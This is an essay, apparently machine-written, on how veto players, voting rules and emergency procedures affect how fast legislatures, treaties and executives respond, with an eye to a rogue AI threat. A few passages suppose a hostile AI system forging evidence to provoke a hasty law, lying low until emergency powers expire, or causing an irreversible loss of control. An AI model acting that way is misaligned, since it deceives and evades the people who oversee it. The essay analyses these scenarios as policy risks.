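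A substantive resolution in the UN Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If each member accepted a text with probability 0.95, independently, the Council would succeed in about 77% of rounds, against 46% if it needed all fifteen votes. But if a permanent member opposes a measure on principle, no version can pass, however many rounds are held, unless somebody's position changes. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the veto's effect by requiring a vote to keep sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them.

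Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, show how a consensus rule can delay the regulation of a new technology. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to block progress. The organisation is not neutral, since it campaigns for a ban, but a vote in another UN forum supports its complaint. In October 2026, a committee of the General Assembly, which decides by majority, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

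A month later, the convention's review conference met in Geneva. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference did not authorize negotiations on one, but gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

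This was still some progress. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had left its legal status open. States could agree on a small step and put off the large one, much as Tsebelis would expect with a small winset. A majority vote might have produced a treaty sooner, but the treaty would not have bound states that refused to join, possibly including those building the weapons.

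### The case for keeping vetoes

Tsebelis takes no position on whether having many veto players is good or bad. He observes that whether people want stability or quick change depends on whether they like the status quo. The classic defence of vetoes is that they block bad laws. Tsebelis quotes James Madison, who thought that "sinister combinations" became less likely the more the two chambers of a legislature differed.

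The same arithmetic that applies to delay applies to blocking harmful measures. If each of four independent bodies has a 30% chance of approving a harmful measure, all four approve it only about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). An order to disconnect large data centres on a false alarm could do serious damage, and a second approval that took an hour would add protection with little delay. As before, the calculation assumes that the bodies decide independently. Four bodies that rely on the same faulty report offer little more protection than one.

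Vetoes also make a government's promises more credible, because they make it harder for the government to change its rules and break its word. Tsebelis cites work by Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment where the political system could not change economic rules. That is a correlation, but the reasoning also applies to AI. A state that pauses development in return for a rival's pause wants to know that the rival cannot easily back out.

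Policy stability can also help officials act quickly. Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to be more independent where the legislature has trouble overruling them, so a regulator with adequate powers may be freer to use them when parliament is deadlocked. Every veto player must first approve the law granting those powers. Anyone who later wanted to repeal it, including a hostile AI system with human allies, would also need every veto player's approval.

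## How long laws, regulations and treaties take

George Tsebelis's theory predicts that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows. To test whether it also changes more slowly, researchers can use the European Union's unusually good records, which give the dates when the European Commission proposed each law and when the governments adopted it. The EU and its predecessor, the European Community, have also used different voting rules side by side for decades, so researchers can compare the rules within a single system.

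### Voting rules and speed in the European Union

The Commission proposes laws, and ministers from the member states decide on them in the Council, either unanimously or by a qualified majority. At first the European Parliament only gave a non-binding opinion. In 1987 it gained the power to amend many proposals at a second reading, under the "cooperation" procedure. In 1993 it gained the power to reject some proposals outright, under "codecision".

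Golub's 1999 study *In the Shadow of the Vote?* covers 1,262 directives that the European Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. Directives set goals that each member state then writes into national law. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, the Commission had withdrawn 121, and 135 were still pending. An average of only the adopted directives would leave out many of the slowest cases, so Golub used event history analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival times. With this method, a proposal that has waited five years without a decision counts as a delay of at least five years.

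In this kind of model, a factor with coefficient b changes the expected delay by (eᵇ − 1) × 100 percent. The coefficient for majority voting is −1.36, so in 1974–79 proposals open to a majority vote took 74% less time than those that needed unanimity. A proposal that would have taken 1,000 days under unanimity would have taken about 260.

This result contradicts the usual account that majority voting began to matter only with the Single European Act of 1987. Golub found that the median delay had already fallen from 1,177 days for proposals made in 1974 to 236 days for those made in 1978. The Council adopted many laws after 1987, as Tsebelis notes, but it did not adopt them faster.

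Golub attributes this to the cooperation procedure, which usually accompanied majority voting after 1987 and lengthened delays by 147%. By then, majority voting shortened delays by only 13% compared with unanimity. Together, these effects made a proposal under the new arrangement take roughly twice as long (0.87 × 2.47 ≈ 2.1) as one that required unanimity and only an opinion from Parliament.

Golub attributes the shrinking advantage of majority voting to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979 and threatened to obstruct decisions until she got money back from the Community budget. In his model, delays under majority voting rose by 362% after 1979, even though Britain had no formal veto over those proposals. But his "Thatcher" variable covers every proposal from 1979 onwards, so the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed around then.

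*Divergence or convergence?* (König, 2007) tests the effect of disagreement more directly. It estimates governments' positions from the manifestos of the parties in power and compares them with the time that 9,131 proposals took between 1984 and 1999. In agriculture, trade and the internal market, decisions took longer when the most extreme governments were further apart. Majority voting shortened delays, and Parliament's participation lengthened them modestly. The median delay was about 100 days until the end of the 1980s and about 140 days in the early 1990s. These delays are much shorter than most of Golub's figures, largely because König included regulations and administrative decisions as well as directives.

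Golub and König disagree about whether the sample should include regulations. Golub left them out because many are routine, such as yearly updates to farm prices. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, replied with the Council's agendas, which separate items that ministers approve in bulk from items that they still need to discuss. Between July 1987 and October 1993, ministers had to discuss 362 regulations and only 129 directives. But those were 16% of the regulations and 27% of the directives, so Golub was right that directives were more contentious in those years. In the late 1990s, regulations were more contentious.

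The estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, called the results of four earlier studies unreliable and offered new estimates. Golub and Steunenberg (2007) re-analysed his data in *How Time Affects EU Decision-Making*. According to König, who was on the other side of the dispute, their results contradicted earlier findings on majority voting after 1987, on Parliament's role after 1993, and on Thatcher. An earlier study in the table, Schulz and König (2000), reached the same conclusions about majority voting and Parliament as König's later one.

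| Study | Sample | Method | Faster with | Slower with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golub (1999) | 1,262 directives, 1974–95 | Log-logistic model | Majority voting | Parliament's participation |
| Schulz and König | 5,183 proposals of all binding types, 1984–95 | Log-logistic model | Majority voting | Parliament's participation |
| König (2007) | 9,131 proposals of all binding types, 1984–99 | Log-logistic model | Majority voting | Parliament's participation, disagreement |
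| Golub (2007) | 1,669 directives, from 1968 | Cox regression | Majority voting, enlargement | Parliament's powers, extreme disagreement |

(A log-logistic model assumes that a proposal's chance of adoption follows a particular curve over time, often rising and then falling. Cox regression leaves the shape of the curve open.)

### Whether more veto players mean longer delays

The European data confirm part of the prediction. All four studies in the table found that decisions came faster when no single government could block them, but they do not show that every additional veto player causes delay. Greece joined in 1981, and Spain and Portugal in 1986, which gave three more governments a veto wherever decisions had to be unanimous. Golub found no slowdown after either enlargement, and his later study found that enlargement sped decisions up.

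Tsebelis would expect this if the newcomers were "absorbed", like the regulator in the invented example, though a simple count of veto players would not predict it. Golub's explanation is similar. Applicants must accept existing European law before joining, so members tend to admit countries that already agree with them.

Parliament's effect is harder to interpret. Delays were 147% longer under cooperation, where Parliament could not block a law on its own, and 174% longer under codecision, where it could. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the additional reading and bargaining, not from the veto. The effect of the voting rules is also uncertain, because governments kept unanimity for sensitive subjects such as taxation, which might have taken longer under any rule.

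More recent figures, from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024), are simple averages for the ordinary legislative procedure, the successor to codecision. In the 2019–24 parliamentary term, laws that Parliament and the Council settled at first reading took an average of 17 months, and those that went to a second reading took 39. Both averages cover only completed laws.

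### American bills and regulations

The last steps of American lawmaking are usually quick. After both chambers pass the same text, clerks prepare the final copy, the presiding officers sign it, and Congress presents it to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval* (2022) reports that, for bills whose final text came from a conference between the two chambers, the yearly average time from final passage to presentment never exceeded 11 days over three decades.

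The longest delay the Congressional Research Service identified was 176 days. Some delays were deliberate. In October 1991, for example, Senate leaders held back a bill on unemployment benefits for eight days. According to a press report at the time, they hoped voters would use those days to persuade two senators to help override the president's veto.

Most of the waiting comes before final passage. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026, mainly to find which risks and industries they cover. They also note that several measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and give three examples, of 435, 445 and 664 days, but no average. For comparison, they note that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after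 GPT-5.

These examples are weak evidence of how quickly Congress can act in an emergency. The 664-day measure set up a research fellowship in hydrology and mentioned AI as a possible topic. The 445-day measure provided AI training for government purchasing officials. Neither was especially urgent. Calendar time includes months when nobody works on a bill, so a long duration often means that Congress had other priorities, not that it was unable to act.

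All three measures also became law, as fewer than one bill in twenty has done in recent Congresses. Because most bills never pass, the median bill has no finite time to enactment, and averages that count only enacted bills make Congress look faster than it is for a typical bill. But the low success rate also makes Congress look less able to pass laws than it is, because members introduce many bills that they do not expect to pass.

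Regulations by government agencies can take longer still. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant workplace-safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The auditors blamed procedural requirements, strict judicial review and shifting priorities. Other agencies may be faster or slower, but nearly all must normally wait at least 30 days after publishing a finished rule before it takes effect, unless they show good cause to act sooner. In the invented case with a 30-day response window, that wait alone would use up all the available time.

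### Three treaties

A treaty usually needs the consent of its negotiators and then ratification by each state's own institutions. In *Delayed Ratification*, a statistical study of bilateral investment treaties, Haftel and Thompson (2013) found that domestic constraints on a government affect how long it takes to ratify, which supports the link between veto players and delay. Treaties among many states also set conditions for entry into force, which vary widely.

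| Treaty | Negotiations began | Text adopted | Condition for entry into force | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| Law of the Sea Convention | December 1973 | April 1982 | Any 60 states | November 1994 | 20 years 11 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | All of 44 listed states | Not yet | Nearly 33 years so far |

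The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, entered into force more than fourteen years after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about these chemicals in 1974. The first limits on production began six months after it entered into force. The protocol is a standard example of fast diplomacy, but the two years of talks on the protocol itself followed negotiations on its parent convention, which had begun in 1982. Counting only from the start of formal negotiations, or from the introduction of a bill, therefore leaves out much of the response latency.

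Later changes could be faster. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of members (with some further conditions) can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. The new limits bind every member about six months after formal notice, without ratification.

The Law of the Sea Convention took so long partly because negotiators sought consensus on a single package covering subjects as different as fishing, shipping and seabed mining. They needed more than eight years to agree on a text. Many industrial countries then stayed out because they disliked the rules on seabed mining, which a 1994 agreement changed. The delay probably mattered less than it seems, since many states were already following other parts of the text, such as the 200-mile economic zones.

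Negotiators finished the text of the nuclear test ban treaty in under three years. India blocked consensus in the conference that had drafted it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can enter into force only if all 44 states it lists ratify it, so each of them has a veto. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. If each listed state had independently been 95% likely to ratify, the chance that all 44 would do so would have been only about 10% (0.95⁴⁴).

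Still, the test ban may have had some effect without being in force. North Korea is the only state that announced nuclear test explosions in the first quarter of this century. The treaty can't be the only reason, because several nuclear powers had stopped testing before it existed.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI according to how risky its uses are. It bans a few practices and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire.

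| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 20 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | 26 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 32 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval | 37 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans begin to apply | 45 |
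| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 December 2027 | First high-risk duties begin | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Remaining high-risk duties begin | 87 |

The 37 months to final approval were more than twice the average for laws that, like this one, Parliament and the Council settle at first reading. The law took this long partly because the technology changed while they were working on it. The Commission's proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council agreed its position, and negotiators spent much of 2023 arguing over how to regulate the models behind such products. The slower side in Boyd's theory has a similar problem, although OpenAI wasn't trying to make the draft obsolete.

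Negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models late, but these took effect before most of the high-risk duties, which had been central to the proposal from the start. The general-purpose duties began 32 months after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, arguing that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have applied.

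A study that measured only the time to adoption would therefore record 37 months for the Act, although some of its main duties will begin more than seven years after the proposal. It would count the decision part of response latency but leave out much of the execution.

Parliament and the Council can work much faster than they did on the Act. Both also had to agree to the postponement, and it took only about eight months. Postponing a duty is much simpler than designing one, but the approaching deadline also gave both institutions a reason to finish.

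### Congress and AI, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of closed meetings on AI with company heads, researchers and others. He and three other senators published a roadmap for legislation in May 2024, and a bipartisan House task force published its recommendations in December. That Congress ended without passing a law on the safety of the most advanced models.

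Each Congress lasts two years, and its unfinished bills lapse when it ends. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but the official timeline then starts over. In June 2024, senators introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The bill lapsed at the end of the year. Senators reintroduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it that May, eleven months after it was first introduced. Counting only from its reintroduction would give four months.

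Much of the argument in 2025 was about regulating AI less, and some members of Congress spent their time on AI trying to prevent regulation. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Broader safety bills followed in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview from 18 November, describes several. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had co-chaired the House task force, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Other members'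 proposals included an AI Kill Switch Act. Three and a half years after Altman's testimony, Congress had still not set binding safety rules for the developers of the most advanced models.

For most of those three and a half years, members of Congress disagreed about whether there was anything to respond to, and many preferred no new rules. The period is therefore a poor measure of how fast Congress can respond to AI when members agree that it should. Disagreement could also delay action in a crisis if the evidence were ambiguous, but a shock that changed members' minds might remove that delay.

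Events after the November 2026 elections suggest as much. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and voters around the country approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that senators had introduced only in September. It would, among other things, protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centres. The bill still faced amendments and a final vote, and it does not address rogue AI, but the 73 votes were far more than the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

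That vote fell in the "lame-duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. Crowell & Moring thought Congress might also use the session to restrict exports of AI chips. They expected the main fight over AI safety to come in the new Congress, but were uncertain about the scope and timing of any law. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 if they have not passed. If a sponsor reintroduces one that month and it becomes law by the summer, its official record will span about six months.

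## How fast legislatures have acted in emergencies

Legislatures that take years over an ordinary law can pass an emergency one in days. In February 1972, a court ruled that the army had no legal powers of arrest, search and seizure in Northern Ireland. The ruling became public around midday, and by three o'clock the government had promised a new law that day. Both Houses of Parliament changed the law before most people could have read the judgment, which was still arriving in instalments by telex. The constitutional lawyer Anthony Bradley described these events to the inquiry for the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), one of the few general studies of such laws.

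Six later laws, four American and two British, show how fast legislatures have dealt with larger emergencies.

| Law | Trigger | Proposal | Enactment | Days from trigger | Days from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force (US) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 12 September | 18 September | 7 | 6 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 19 September | 26 October | 45 | 37 |
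| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (US) | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 20 September | 3 October | 18 | 13 |
| CARES Act (US) | WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 19 March | 27 March | 16 | 8 |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 19 March | 25 March | 14 | 6 |
| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act (UK) | Owner refuses to buy raw materials, April 2025 | 12 April | 12 April | A few | 0 |

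A 2001 joint resolution of Congress allowed President Bush to use force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007), party leaders bypassed the committees and negotiated the text directly with the White House. On 14 September the Senate passed it by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. The Senate had agreed to hold no more votes until after the following Wednesday, so any House amendment would have delayed passage by several days.

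In 2008 the US Congress passed a bank rescue four days after the House rejected an earlier version. The Treasury had asked for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets, in a proposal about three pages long. The House voted down a longer bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the Dow Jones index fell by 777 points the same day. The Senate added tax breaks and higher limits on deposit insurance, and the House passed the amended bill by 263 votes to 171 on 3 October.

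Britain's steel law was the fastest of the six. Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), the official record, shows that the House met at eleven on a Saturday morning and had to finish its work on the bill by two o'clock. An opposition spokesman complained that his party had seen the text only 90 minutes before the sitting. The Lords passed the bill unamended, the King approved it, and ministers could use its powers that day.

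### When the clock starts and stops

The table counts from when the alarm became general, but response latency begins at the first detectable sign. Chinese officials reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Counted from that day, the Coronavirus Act took 85 days and the CARES Act, which sent money to American households and businesses, took 87. In the steel debate, the same opposition spokesman said that anyone following the story had seen the crisis coming for months.

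Carrying out the laws could take weeks more. American forces began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, 26 days after the attacks. The Treasury made its first investments in banks under the rescue law on 28 October 2008, 43 days after Lehman Brothers failed. With a 30-day response window, as in the invented example, the bank rescue would have become law in time but taken effect almost two weeks late.

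### What the fast cases had in common

Each of the six laws followed an event that legislators could see for themselves or in widespread news reports. Legislators also broadly agreed on its cause. In 2008 they disagreed about the remedy, but they agreed that banks were failing.

In most of the cases, officials also had a draft or a plan to work from. In April 2008, two Treasury officials wrote a "break the glass" memo on rescuing the banks. The Coronavirus Act drew on a draft bill for an influenza pandemic that officials had prepared after a 2016 exercise. Where no draft existed, the text could be short or modeled on an existing law. The operative part of the 2001 authorization is little more than a long sentence, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the Commons that his steel bill broadly copied the powers available under an existing emergency law.

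Finally, party leaders were willing to set aside the usual procedure, and other members let them. In the US Senate, a single senator's objection can sometimes prevent this.

If an AI threat stayed hidden, legislators would have no event to respond to. If it did visible damage but the cause was unclear, identifying the cause could use up the time available to act, and leaders would find it harder to persuade their members to waive procedure. The only thing people can fully control in advance is whether a draft bill is ready. The AI bills already before Congress could serve as drafts, even if none of them passes in ordinary times.

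Legislatures have acted more slowly, or not at all, in emergencies without such agreement. In February 2016, the Obama administration asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus, which was already causing birth defects in Latin America. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after months of argument, partly over funding for Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception and abortions. In December 2012, a gunman murdered twenty children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. A bill to extend background checks on gun buyers then failed in the Senate, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The shooting was as visible as any event in the table, but senators disagreed about the remedy.

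The table includes neither case because it lists only laws that passed. The average number of days to pass its six laws would be the same whether there had been six emergencies or sixty. The six laws show that legislatures can sometimes act within days, but we can't estimate from them how likely a legislature is to do so next time.

### The quality of hurried laws

Acting quickly does little good if a legislature is wrong about what happened. In August 1964, President Johnson told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin on August 2 and again on August 4. On August 7, the House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2 to authorize him to take "all necessary measures" in response. Officials had drafted a similar resolution that spring, and legislators agreed on the cause of the crisis, so all the conditions for speed were present. The second attack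 almost certainly never happened. Within hours of reporting it, the commander at the scene cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the contacts. The administration did not share these doubts with Congress, and it used the resolution as legal support for a war in which tens of thousands of Americans died.

Legislators may respond too late to a hidden attack, or too soon to one that never happened. A hostile AI system that could forge evidence might find it easier to provoke a hasty law against someone else than to prevent one against itself.

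The 2001 authorization responded to a real attack, and Congress improved the text before passing it. Leading members refused the White House's request for power "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote he also refused to add words extending the power to actions inside the United States. So legislators can deliberate usefully in three days. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration later cited the law as authority for electronic surveillance without the approval of the court that normally supervises it. The law also had no expiry date, and later presidents applied it to groups such as Islamic State, which split from al-Qaeda more than a decade after the vote.

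British emergency laws have also outlasted the emergencies that prompted them. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after the IRA's bombings in Guildford and Birmingham, with powers that would lapse after six months unless renewed. It renewed them in one form or another year after year, and in 2000 it made many of them permanent. In 2008, ministers used a 2001 anti-terrorism law to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank.

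It is harder to establish whether haste usually makes laws worse. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad". When pressed for examples of rushed laws that had proved redundant or unworkable, its representative could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which the Commons had debated through the night. The minister responsible for that act blamed later amendments for its problems. Sir Joseph Pilling, a retired civil servant who had run the Northern Ireland Office, thought the office's hurried bills had stood up quite well and pointed out that some laws prove faulty even after exhaustive scrutiny. Neither side can show how much of the trouble comes from speed without a comparison of hurried and unhurried laws of similar difficulty.

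Some errors look like the result of haste. In May 2020, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 cases that police had charged under the Coronavirus Act and found that every charge was wrong. The act covered potentially infectious people, but police had often used it against people who had only broken the lockdown, an offence under different rules. Officers were applying two new sets of rules introduced within a day or so of each other.

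Haste can also make a law broader than its purpose requires. Reynolds wanted to control only British Steel, but a bill about one company would have required a more complex procedure, so his bill covered any steel business in England. UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) lets the minister do almost anything an owner could do with a plant, if the owner disobeys the minister's directions or seems likely to. Ghazi, a legal researcher, objects in *Anything but Ironclad* that disobeying a direction is a crime, although the directions need no approval from Parliament.

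The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) calls for sunset and review clauses in fast-tracked bills and describes the fast track as unsuitable for permanent changes. Several members proposed a sunset clause for the steel act, but the Commons ran out of time before debating it. Ministers opposed it because a fixed end date would weaken their position against the owner, who could wait for the powers to expire. They promised regular reports instead, and were still making them ten months later, according to UK Parliament's *British Steel* (2026). The same objection could apply to emergency powers over an AI system that was able to lie low until they expired. A law could reduce that danger by letting the powers continue while a stated condition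 held.

The one-day steel act did give Parliament time to pass a more considered law. A bill to let the government nationalise steel companies was before the Commons in May 2026 and became law on 15 July, according to the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* page. Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* records that the Lords amended the bill so that its main powers could be extended by only two years at a time. Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* lists a clause repealing the one-day act.

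*How Not to Embarrass the Future*, by the American legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), argues that lawmakers are far more likely to err by regulating AI rashly than by waiting too long. The paper's reasons are that statutes are hard to remove and that rules written for today's models will soon apply to systems they do not fit. Dickinson and Frazier would leave most problems to the courts, which learn case by case. Their argument is strong for harms that a court can remedy afterwards, but it does not apply to an irreversible loss of control, because courts can learn only from injuries that people survive. They do allow narrow, temporary statutes for new systemic risks, and an emergency law against a rogue AI system could be one.

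### Executive speed and democratic deliberation

One answer to the risk that legislatures will act too slowly, or make mistakes by hurrying, is to leave emergencies to the executive. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for this in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), written to win support for the new American constitution. He thought that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group, and that a country needs these qualities to defend itself. But he thought that quick decisions in a legislature do more harm than good, and that disagreement between parties there encourages caution.

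The best reply to Hamilton is that one person is also easier to mislead than a group. Johnson had every advantage that Hamilton listed, yet he acted on a false report. An adversary would have trouble stopping a single decisive president from acting, since there would be no group in which to find a weak member, but it could lead the government to act wrongly by deceiving only the president.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, defend executive power in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argue that in a crisis the executive has better information and can act faster, so judges and legislators should defer to it, as they usually do. They also argue that politics restrains a modern president more than law does, because a president needs the public's trust to govern. The bank rescue supports their argument. Congress rewrote the Treasury's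 proposal and added oversight, but left the wording so broad that within two weeks the Treasury had switched from buying mortgage assets to buying shares in banks.

Posner and Vermeule's account is weakest when the threat is secret. The public can punish a president who mishandles a war or a bank run because it can see the results. It could not easily judge a president who claimed that a hidden AI system justified seizing data centres, or one who denied that such a system existed. They could answer that legislators would know little more than the public. Most wouldn't, but a few could receive secret briefings, and in 2001 a few leaders were enough to narrow the text.

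The political theorist William Scheuerman worries about the trend that Posner and Vermeule accept. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), he argues that the separation of powers assumes that legislators make general rules for the future, judges look back at past cases, and executives deal with the present. As economic and social life speeds up, general rules go out of date sooner, and legislatures hand over more discretion to people who can act at once. A legislature may seem to keep pace while giving up the deliberation that justifies having one. Eric Metcalfe of the legal charity JUSTICE told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that he knew of no case in the previous 20 or 30 years when Parliament had refused a government's request to fast-track a bill.

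One objection to Scheuerman is that protecting deliberation is no use if it ends after the point of no return. But legislatures seldom have to choose between taking one day and taking one year. In 2008, Parliament took just under three weeks to pass a law on anonymous witnesses after a court decision had put criminal convictions at risk. The government had time for limited consultation, and the Law Society thought its own advice had improved the law, though critics still found the debate too short. If officials have a month, passing a bill in a day reduces scrutiny to save time they may not need, although in an emergency they may not know how long they have.

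In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues that emergencies do not rule out thought, and that people should do the thinking beforehand and turn it into habits and procedures. People who learn cardiopulmonary resuscitation act within seconds because they have practised steps that others worked out in advance. She gives the Swiss system of nuclear shelters as another example, and treats the constitutional requirement that Congress declare war as the same kind of procedure.

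British experience gives some support to Scarry's case for preparing before an emergency. In 1969, as the crisis in Northern Ireland grew, the home secretary commissioned draft laws and a handbook called *The Passage of Bills with Unusual Expedition*. Nobody needed them for four years. Sir John Chilcot, a former head of the Northern Ireland Office, said that when they were needed, preparing the procedure proved as important as preparing the text. But Scarry also wants citizens to share in the thinking, and officials sometimes prepared without them. The Home Office drew up plans for the 1974 terrorism law a year in advance, and the legal scholar Clive Walker objects that it kept them secret until Parliament was least likely to resist.

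The strongest objection to Scarry is that resuscitation works because hearts tend to fail in familiar ways, whereas an intelligent opponent can choose an unfamiliar form of attack. Even without such an opponent, existing emergency powers may not cover the emergency at hand. Britain already had a general emergency law in 2025, the Civil Contingencies Act, but a minister told the Commons that the danger to the steelworks did not meet its conditions. Parliament had to pass a new law that day, and it still had time to do so because the blast furnaces had not gone cold.

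## Authority delegated in advance and automatic triggers

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive in less than half that time. Even a parliament that can pass a law in a day would be far too slow to respond. Governments that fear such attacks therefore decide beforehand. They can give a named commander pre-delegated authority, which is permission to act without asking again, or set an automatic trigger, which is a rule that puts a measure into effect when a stated condition is met. Stock exchanges, treaty negotiators and the World Bank have used similar arrangements against slower dangers.

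### Nuclear weapons

President Eisenhower gave American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, first for air defence in the mid-1950s and then, in May 1957, more widely. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the detailed instructions that followed. The heads of Strategic Air Command, the European Command and a few other commands could use the weapons if an enemy attacked the United States or a major American force abroad and they had no time or means to reach the president. Their authority lasted only until they could reach him or his successor.

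Eisenhower tightened the drafts so that no commander would assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". But the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. As Burr points out, if Soviet-bloc troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

The condition about communications was also weaker than it looks. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Pacific commander's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. The commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had also passed similar authority down to officers below him. So part of the condition was routinely met, and more people could act on it than Eisenhower had in mind. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike,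 Files Show*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept the instructions. As far as anyone knows, no commander ever used them, so nobody can say whether the careful wording would have worked in a crisis.

The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that relied on far fewer people. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how it worked from interviews with Russians who designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff would switch it on by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station near Moscow. Instruments there would monitor for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If they detected both, the equipment would compose a launch order and transmit it to special rockets, with only a small team present for some mechanical steps. The rockets would fly over the Soviet missile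 fields for half an hour and signal the missiles to launch. In a test in November 1984, one of these rockets took off, and a missile in Kazakhstan launched on its signal 40 minutes later.

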